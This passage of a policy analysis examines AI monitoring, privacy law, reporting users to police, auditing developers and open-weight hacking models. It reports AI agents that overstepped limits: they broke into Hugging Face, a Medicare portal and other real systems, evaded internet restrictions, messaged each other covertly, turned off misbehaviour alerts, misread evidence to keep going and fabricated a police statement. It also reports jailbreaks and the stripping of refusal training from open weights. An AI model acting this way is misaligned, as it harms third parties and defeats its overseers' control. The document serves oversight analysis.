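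This distinction protects users from compulsory surveillance, but it also gives providers a reason not to search for abuse. Providers that search have to pay reviewers, file reports and risk a fine if they miss one, and they can avoid these duties by not searching. Meta, for example, can detect abuse material on public Facebook pages but not in encrypted WhatsApp messages. A duty to report hackers could similarly encourage AI companies to offer more zero data retention, or to move their models onto customers' own devices.

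Congress could try to close this gap by requiring providers to search, but courts might then treat the searches as the government's own. Prosecutors could lose any evidence found without a warrant, which might make attackers harder to convict. The American system therefore relies on providers having their own reasons to search.

The line between private and government searches is also less clear than the rule suggests. In *Rosenow*, Facebook automatically reviewed an account whenever a police request mentioned child safety. An FBI agent who asked for basic account information therefore received evidence from private messages that she would otherwise have needed a warrant to obtain. The majority accepted this. Judge Graber dissented over Yahoo's searches, arguing that the government had known about and acquiesced in them and that Yahoo's motives were tied to law enforcement. A developer that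 reviewed all of a customer's prompts whenever police asked for billing records would invite the same dispute.

Automated review may also create a need for a warrant. Police may generally repeat a private company's search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. Appeals courts disagree about how this rule applies to reports of child abuse material, according to Inside Privacy. If software flagged the hospital conversations and nobody at the provider read them, an officer who opened the text would learn more than anyone at the company knew, so the officer might well need a warrant.

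Such reports also suit hacking less well than abuse material. An abusive image is illegal whoever holds it, but the same hacking activity could be an attack or an authorised test. If a provider cannot tell which it is seeing, it cannot report an "apparent violation" with much confidence.

Even accurate reports do not guarantee a fast response. Yahoo reported Rosenow in December 2014 and again a year later. The second report did not reach the agent on the case until January 2017, and the FBI arrested Rosenow that summer. By contrast, some of the AI-assisted thefts that Google and Anthropic described took hours.

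### The European position

European law limits these powers more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies when a classifier processes information about an identifiable person. The provider must have a legal ground, collect only the data it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Network security can be a legitimate ground, but keeping every prompt in case it matters later is harder to justify than keeping only flagged prompts. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, which might include closing a professional's account.

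The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. Legislators wrote it for messages between people, so it is unclear whether it covers conversations with a model. It restricts messaging services so strictly that in 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary exemption to let them keep searching voluntarily for child abuse material. Providers in Europe may therefore need specific legal permission even for searches they choose to make.

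The Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store, but requires hosting services to notify the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This resembles the American distinction between reporting and searching. It is debatable which AI services count as hosts.

The EU's highest court has also restricted compulsory record-keeping. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data on everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. In 2020 it let countries require general retention of such data for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security, but not just to fight crime. Those records showed who contacted whom, and prompts reveal much more, so a European law that made providers keep everyone's prompts would probably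 not survive a legal challenge. A Scottish lawyer told TechRadar that Britain has no special rules on how AI companies hand over conversations (*You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*).

### Proposals to tell governments about users

Companies already voluntarily report some users to law enforcement. TechRadar reported that a Florida woman faced charges in October 2026 after Anthropic's system flagged her conversations and the company contacted the police. According to Сега, OpenAI alerted the FBI about a man who had described plans to hurt his former girlfriend.

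Since a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, Canada has debated whether to make such reports compulsory. OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months before the shooting without telling the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) recounts that the company had concluded the activity did not show an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI later said it would report the same account under its revised rules. The killer also had a second account, so the ban had not kept her off the service.

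Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, asks who should set the threshold for reporting and who should check it. Requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but outsiders cannot judge a threshold that companies keep private. Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law, told CKOM that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone contacts the police. That would move the judgment away from the company, but more people would read the conversations.

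Canada's Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in September, would make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful content and set up procedures for conversations about self-harm or violence. Bruno and CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) describe the bill without mentioning a general duty to report users to the police. Even if it included one, a threshold based on physical harm would miss most data theft.

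De Mello Barreto found in 2025 that AI companies in the United States had legal ways to report serious threats to authorities but no clear duty to do so. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes a 2026 bill that would require developers to report incidents, but not suspicious customers. An incident report might still identify a customer, and Capitol Releases notes that the bill would let officials share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The closest precedent for compulsory reports on users is the Cooper Davis Act, a 2023 Senate bill that would have required technology companies to report suspected drug crimes to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

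The most developed American proposal for dealing with hacking and other serious misuse is a shared centre for threat information. In July, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed an AI threat fusion centre. Hersman argues that officials and Anthropic had no established process or shared set of facts when the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, so they made up the rules as they went. Agencies also hold secret intelligence about how hostile groups seek these capabilities, and developers need it to recognise those groups. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has also proposed a single federal point for combining information about AI risks, and two other Washington think tanks want the government to share more with developers.

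Such a centre would not need to receive anyone's prompts. Officials could tell developers which methods a foreign espionage group uses, and developers could send back the internet addresses, malicious code and techniques they found in confirmed cases. A 2015 American law allowed companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks if they first removed irrelevant personal information. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress then revived it only temporarily. Sharing full conversations would be far more intrusive and would require an exception in the Stored Communications Act or a warrant. Hersman's case for cooperation is strong where information about methods is enough, but it does not by itself justify routine reports on named users.

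### Objections and the safeguards offered in reply

The digital-rights group EFF (2025) argues that people would be afraid to use AI to learn, express themselves or seek help if officials could read their chats without a warrant. A security researcher who thinks that asking about a flaw in a power grid might put their name on a government list may use an open-weight model instead, or leave the flaw alone. According to The Verge, EFF also warned that the Cooper Davis Act's vague duties and criminal penalties would lead companies to report innocent people. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that compulsory reporting would make companies watch private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's constitutional rights.

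De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards. Automated systems would look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as an attempt to hack critical infrastructure. The law would forbid companies from sending officials unflagged conversations in bulk. Companies would delete the data after a set time unless a warrant required them to keep it. Police could not use the material for other purposes, even if they discovered a lesser crime. An independent board would watch for gradual expansion of the system, and people could sue over improper access.

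A narrow trigger for reports would help ordinary users more than testers and researchers, who are more likely to ask how to attack a power grid. A better trigger would be a case that a human reviewer has confirmed with evidence from outside the conversation, such as a victim's report. This would reduce false reports but catch fewer attacks early. It would also guard against AI agents sending made-up information to the police. During testing, one of Anthropic's agents sent a made-up witness statement to a police website, according to TechRadar.

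Deleting records prevents anyone from seizing them later, but courts can order companies to keep them. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The judge later narrowed the order, but Suarez and Mieczkowski note that OpenAI's opponents in the case could still demand the data already saved. A law that promised deletion would therefore have to restrict civil lawsuits as well as the police.

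Limits on reuse are probably the hardest to maintain. An officer who receives a report about hacking and finds evidence of fraud will want to act on it, and a later government can ask Congress to widen the permitted uses. A rule requiring courts to exclude such evidence would be stronger than an agency's promise not to use it. The independent board would need access to the reports, including those that never led to a case, because innocent people cannot complain about reports they never learn of.

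With these safeguards, the loss of liberty seems acceptable for warrants aimed at named accounts and for reports on confirmed attacks, but not for a government requirement that providers search everyone's prompts. A duty to store every prompt is also hard to defend when most users have done nothing suspicious. If the law lets providers decide whether to search, though, the public still depends on them to do it voluntarily.

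## Checking the developers' own use and their own monitoring

Providers that search their records voluntarily can stop, and outsiders might never find out. The fourth premise in the case for monitoring is that someone other than the developer can check the records. At present the developer usually chooses what to record, reads the records itself and decides what to disclose, so monitoring also depends on the developer's voluntary commitment.

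An outside body could change this if it could confirm that monitoring runs where the developer says it does, that the records are complete, and that alerts lead to action. OpenAI and Anthropic fell short on all three in 2026. The best-documented failures involve the companies' own AI agents rather than their customers.

### Why the developer's own use matters

Developers use a new model before anyone else. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to also be the most sophisticated users, working with models more capable than any on sale. Developers may also switch off safeguards on purpose, because a test of how well a model can hack would measure very little if a classifier blocked every attempt. The copy in a developer's test environment may therefore be the most dangerous one, and monitoring customers' use does not cover it.

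Outside checks on these tests also raise fewer privacy problems than checks on customers' use. A hospital's prompts may contain patients' data, but in a hacking test the developer or its contractor writes the prompt, an AI agent does the work, and the target is supposed to be fictional. An inspector could read most of the records without learning anything about a customer.

### The incidents of 2026

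Agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in back to May, when agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent both. An internal team saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The leaders who handled the crash did not realise how significant the messages were. The company repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests. By July 8 agents had found new ways to reach the internet. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing.

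OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on July 16. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's first security alert came on July 19. The company made the connection the next day, and on July 21 it told Hugging Face and the public.

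iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's report on the delay contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own timeline, published in August, still puts its first alert three days after the victim's public announcement.

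OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work.

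OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on July 23, and by the next day the company had found three intrusions into real organisations' systems, spread over six runs. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

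Nobody was monitoring these tests in real time, though Anthropic had kept the transcripts. It sent notices to the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The earliest intrusion dated from April, but the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's July review missed a fourth intrusion, from January. The company found it in August, when it was assembling transcripts for an investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR and discovered a set that its earlier search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other intrusions as serious.

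Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents, which in July it had described as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence selectively so they could continue the task. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Although Anthropic published quickly and later corrected itself, anyone relying on the July account would have had the wrong number of intrusions and probably an incomplete explanation.

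The Australian government announced the Medicare breach in September, about three months after it happened. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and read non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

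OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs that it started after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents released in parliament, reported that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12 but did not write to the agency that runs Medicare until September 10. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and the prime minister promised to examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

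| Incident | Monitoring at the time | Who noticed the intrusion first | Time until the developer contacted the victim | Time until the developer told the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Reasoning monitors existed but did not cover these tests | Hugging Face | 10 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic, first three intrusions | Transcripts kept, nobody watching live | Anthropic, in a later review | Three to four months for the earliest | Three to four months for the earliest |
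| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | Transcripts kept, nobody watching live | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | More than six months | More than seven months |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Records kept, no live alert reported | OpenAI, in a later review | 83 days | About 14 weeks, when the Australian government announced it |

Of the victims known to have responded, only Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, so for the rest, the developer's records were the main evidence of one. The other cases in the table became known because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to search old records and tell the victims what they found.

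A developer can also know about an incident without disclosing it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and wrote about 17,000 posts on it. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it, and that unnamed employees had known for weeks. The researchers could investigate because the wiki kept its own public record, whereas most test runs leave no trace outside the developer's systems.

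OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such behaviour in mid-September. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee can now propose a case for publication, but technical staff decide which cases to publish. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In the same statement, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), it argued that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". Outsiders still see only the cases that OpenAI selects, and the company warns that these do not show how often its models misbehave.

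In October OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). An inspector who finds the monitors working therefore cannot assume that they will still work a month later.

### What the law makes developers report

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that make developers report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena note that all three laws define the term identically, as four kinds of incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 intrusions is known to have come close to causing such harm.

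The remaining kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack might meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all. The agents did bypass OpenAI's restrictions, though whether they deceived anyone is debatable. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

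The other incidents fit the definition even less well. In the Medicare case, the agent got around the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's. Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake, and the company found that they never tried to hide their actions. The developers could therefore have kept all these incidents secret without breaking any of the three laws. If a law did apply, the report would need little more than a date and a short summary.

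Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring developers to report unexpected behaviour and safety failures before anyone is hurt, and letting an agency adjust the categories and investigate. They would accept a brief notice first and a full report later. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its first account was fast but needed correcting. Arnold and Llerena also want regular reports on models that developers use only internally. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But if a company has to report only the assessments it chooses to make, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, it can reduce its obligations by assessing less.

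Some state laws also restrict whom officials can share such assessments with. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the federal government usually has the expertise and authority to respond to national security threats. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could set up a national incident reporting system. Thallam attributes the testing failures to badly built test environments, which long-standing security standards could have prevented. If so, inspectors could prevent many incidents just by checking the test environments before testing begins.

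The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines such incidents mainly by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so reading aggregate health statistics would probably not qualify. The code of practice covers more incidents and gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

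Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and other information, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could plausibly cover a developer's monitoring records when the Commission needs them to judge compliance.

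The Act's coverage of a developer's own use is less clear. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers the internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The exemption is harder to claim for a model that a developer both sells and uses internally. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites legal research concluding that the Act applies to AI systems used internally with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what this requires while a model is running.

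Prosecutors could in theory investigate without a reporting law. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if an employee had done what OpenAI's agents did, the company's reports would read like a confession. But the main American hacking law requires prosecutors to prove that the unauthorised access was knowing or intentional, and no person at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, would not bring such a case under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and security lawyer, thinks developers will find it harder to plead ignorance after several incidents. That could make them more careful, but it could also discourage them from publishing incidents that prosecutors might later cite as proof of knowledge.

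### Who could do the checking

An auditor could check much of a developer's monitoring without reading every record. Suppose the auditor has a full list of test runs and picks n of them at random. If a share f of all runs had no monitor, the chance of finding at least one of those is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Auditors can test whether a developer's monitors are running much more easily than they can confirm that nothing went wrong. If 1% of runs were unmonitored, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, and a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those only about 1.3% of the time.

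The calculation depends on a full list of runs, which the auditor should get from a source other than the monitoring team, such as the system that assigns computing power to each run. Otherwise the developer could leave out a group of runs by mistake, as Anthropic did in July, or on purpose. The auditor could also test the response to alerts by staging a harmless imitation of an escape and timing how long the staff take to respond. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be a definite standard for that test.

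The companies that signed the White House Accord choose their own outside auditors. An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business may be reluctant to examine what the company would rather keep private.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face attack and published their own report the day OpenAI released its account. OpenAI (2026) had announced that the two would also disclose the terms of their engagement, which helps readers judge how independent they were. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. The prospect of an outside review also improved Anthropic's own search, because the company found the fourth intrusion while preparing for METR.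 But METR came in only after the damage was done, and it needed an invitation, which a developer with more to hide might never have given.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a more permanent arrangement in 2025. Private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This could bring in specialists faster than a new agency could hire them, and give companies a financial reason to cooperate. But if developers could choose their certifier, certifiers would have a reason to be lenient. Because the legal protection covers customers' misuse, it might not persuade a developer to share records of its own tests unless the certifier required them.

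A regulator with a legal right to inspect logs would not need the developer's permission. It could visit without notice, compare several companies and punish any that misled it. The table gives a rough assessment of how well each kind of checker could check developers' own use and monitoring.

| Checker | Whether monitoring runs | Whether records are complete | Whether alerts lead to action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
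| Auditor hired by the developer | Good, with a full list of runs | Fair, if the list comes from a separate system | Good, through case files and staged incidents |
| Invited evaluator such as METR | Good for the period agreed | Limited by what the developer supplies | Good for the incident under review |
| Private certifier | Depends on the licence conditions | Depends on the licence conditions | Depends on the licence conditions |
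| Regulator with inspection powers | Good, if it has the expertise | Best, since it can demand other records to compare | Good, and it can impose penalties |
| Attestation by hardware | Very good for each machine checked | Poor, since other machines may exist | None |

### What technology can prove

Some of this checking could be automatic. In a September 2026 paper, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms that governments or companies could use to control AI models while they are running. Ansari calls this "inference-time governance", since inference is the process of producing an answer with a trained model. Most existing rules depend instead on how much computing power a developer used to train the model. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

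The paper divides the mechanisms into monitoring, which produces evidence about use; verification, which shows whether that evidence is trustworthy; and enforcement, which limits what a model can do. It gives each mechanism one of four ratings.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployable now (15) | Counting tokens per request; counting reasoning and cached tokens separately; recording which region served a request; identifying accounts and tracing requests | Signing agents' tool requests; reporting capability tests; logging the sources a model retrieved; exposing a model's reasoning | Access licences; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; rules for agents' actions; isolated environments for tools; off-switches |
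| Near-term, about 2 to 3 years (2) | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active | Attestation that a model ran in sealed hardware | None |
| Needs research, about 5 to 10 years (2) | None | Mathematical proof of which model produced an answer; a certificate for each answer | None |
| Speculative (1) | Measuring energy use per request | None | None |

Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms were rated "deployable", the top rating, which means only that at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. Reports of capability tests count as deployable, for example, although an outsider still has to trust the developer to report them honestly. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their agents' work so that their own systems can detect tampering, but they do not offer outsiders an equivalent check. Ansari based the ratings on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and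 AWS, saved in May. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

Ansari also considered who might try to defeat each mechanism. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a state. Fewer are adequate when the adversary is the deployer, the organisation running the model, because it controls the filters and the records. Nine are adequate against a deployer with few resources, two against a moderately capable one and none against a state. Most of the mechanisms assume that the deployer cooperates, and Premise 4 concerns the case where the deployer is also the developer.

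The two methods that hold up against a moderately capable deployer, attestation and signed tool requests, both rely on cryptography. With attestation, a regulator could approve a version of the monitoring program and receive evidence from the hardware that this version was running alongside a model. In the documents Ansari studied, none of the four providers offered this to customers. OpenAI's trial of Private Inference shows that the technology is getting closer to ordinary use, although OpenAI did not design that system to let regulators inspect the company.

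Attestation cannot show that a developer has no other machines. A company could attest that the monitor is running on 10,000 processors while testing a dangerous model on another 500. To rule this out, an inspector would need an inventory of the company's hardware, checked against purchases or electricity use. Ansari likewise concludes that governments need controls on hardware when the organisation running a model will not cooperate.

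Deleted records are easier to detect. Each log entry can include a hash of the entry before it, a short code that changes if the text is altered. If the developer sends the latest hash to an outside body every hour, it cannot later remove or rewrite an older entry without creating a mismatch with the hashes it sent. The outside body receives only hashes, so it learns nothing about the contents. This method only protects records that exist, so it would not have helped with OpenAI's missing monitors, which would have produced no records.

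Mathematical proofs could eventually show which model produced an answer without revealing the model or the prompt. Researchers have done this for small models, but it is far too slow and expensive for the largest ones. An inspector could not use even a perfect proof of this kind to check whether anyone had responded to an alert.

### Objections to outside checking

Developers can object that their records contain trade secrets. Test transcripts may reveal how a company trains its models and what its unreleased models can do, which competitors would pay a lot to know. This is a good reason to have inspectors work on the company's premises and sign confidentiality agreements, but not to refuse inspection altogether. Anthropic evidently considered the risk manageable when it allowed its staff to share confidential information with METR.

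The security risk is more serious. Logs of hacking tests can describe flaws that nobody has repaired, so a regulator's collection of logs from every developer would be a valuable target. An AI agent broke into Medicare's portal, an outdated government system. An inspector who reads samples on site and takes away only findings and hashes would create much less risk than one who copies everything. Outside testers also bring risks, as Anthropic's incidents in Irregular's test environments showed.

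Under every option, inspectors could come to serve the industry they are supposed to check, a problem known as capture. The people who understand these systems well enough to inspect them often come from the developers or hope to work for them. Evaluators also need continued access, which a developer can withdraw after an unwelcome report. Random assignment of auditors, published terms and a legal right of access would help. Protecting developers that voluntarily disclose incidents would also help, because they now face more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

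Public bodies may also lack the skill to use what they receive. OpenAI sent its Medicare notice to a mailbox for security tips. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Arnold and Llerena warn that American states often lack the resources and expertise for such work. Britain's testing body, AISI, shows that a government can build this expertise, but testing a model is different from auditing a company's logs.

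The fourth premise requires that a capable outsider can examine a developer's records. METR's work is evidence that this is possible when the developer agrees. The premise is much weaker if the developer refuses, because no authority discussed here has a clear right to inspect monitoring records routinely, except perhaps the Commission, whose powers are new and uncertain in scope. The premise is weaker still for customers' conversations, because METR's investigation of Anthropic concerns test runs. Privacy law and confidentiality contracts would restrict an outsider who wanted to check how Anthropic handles misuse by customers, and Anthropic itself cannot open some of the logs.

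## Models that run where no provider can watch

The fifth premise in the case for monitoring is that enough dangerous use passes through services that keep records. If an attacker uses a downloaded model, even an inspector with full access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's records would learn nothing about the attack. The premise was easier to defend in April 2026, when nobody could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview. At the end of August, Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities.

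### What a download removes

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own server, their prompts never leave the machine. This privacy helps a hospital analyst and an intruder alike. If either of them uses GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service or a hosting company instead, the company running the model can keep records.

People who run a model themselves can also leave out the classifiers a provider would run alongside it. Training builds refusals into the model's weights, the billions of numbers in its files, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. One common method is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies. The developer cannot ban such a user, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model, because copies are already on other people's machines.

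Attackers may not need to retrain a model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that the security company Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's safeguards. They work at Anthropic, a competitor, and Irregular has built tests for Anthropic. But British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

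### How far behind open-weight models are

The two newest estimates of the gap in months are both for GLM-5.3. In September the US government put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months was for the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed since, but the two newer estimates don't show whether it is still narrowing.

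The gap also depends heavily on the task. The table includes the joint government test of Kimi K3, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and two tests from November. The evaluation company Vals ran one on simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The security firm A Security ran the other on web applications with planted flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

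| Test in 2026 | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, July | Kimi K3, average score 32.2% | Leading US models, 76.2% |
| Developing working exploits, Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3, 12% of attempts | Mythos, 14% |
| Attacks with many stages, Irregular, October | GLM-5.3, 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a different set |
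| Breaking into simulated networks, Vals, November | DeepSeek, 73% of objectives | GPT-6 Sol, 81% |
| Finding planted web flaws, A Security, November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 86% |

Open-weight models do well at finding flaws in ordinary web software and breaking into weakly defended networks, but they are much weaker at the hardest exploits. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 Chrome tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. A Security's result is less impressive than it looks because the comparison included no Anthropic models.

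Hacktron's *php2shell* describes a test closer to a real attack. In October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by about 69% of websites whose server language is known, disclosed two critical flaws. A Hacktron researcher then gave five models a working exploit for them and asked each to adapt it to a different website on an isolated network. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got code to run locally but had not broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours. The two other open-weight models did not complete the first step.

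For an attacker, the gap may be smaller in practice than these results suggest. The government testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers usually get the models with safeguards on. A criminal may therefore have to choose between a strong model that refuses to write an exploit and a weaker one that tries.

### Whether monitoring drives attackers elsewhere

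Critics argue that strict monitoring pushes attackers towards unmonitored models, so the burden falls on everyone else. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, the blogger joshuasaxe181906, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, predicted an underground market in access to open-weight models, like the markets in malware and stolen passwords. Defenders had been refused access to Mythos. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with Western intelligence agencies that governments and companies can no longer limit strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

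There is some evidence that attackers are interested in these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint Security had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. That doesn't show how many attackers switched to GLM-5.2, or whether they did so to avoid monitoring or because it was cheap.

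The evidence that monitored services burden defenders is more direct. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, explain that their firm, Hacktron, tests open-weight models because relying on hosted ones has become risky. A government might impose export controls on a hosted model, or its developer might quietly make it worse at security work. They object more to restrictions than to record-keeping, but providers usually impose both.

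Stricter monitoring could in principle catch fewer attackers. The share of all dangerous use that monitoring catches is

s × r

where s is the share that passes through services that keep records, and r is the share of this that the monitors recognise. If s is 70% and r is 60%, monitoring catches 42% of dangerous use. Suppose stricter rules raise r to 80% but drive away enough attackers to reduce s to 50%. Monitoring then catches 40%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured s. The stricter rules might still reduce the total harm, because the attackers who left would be working with weaker models.

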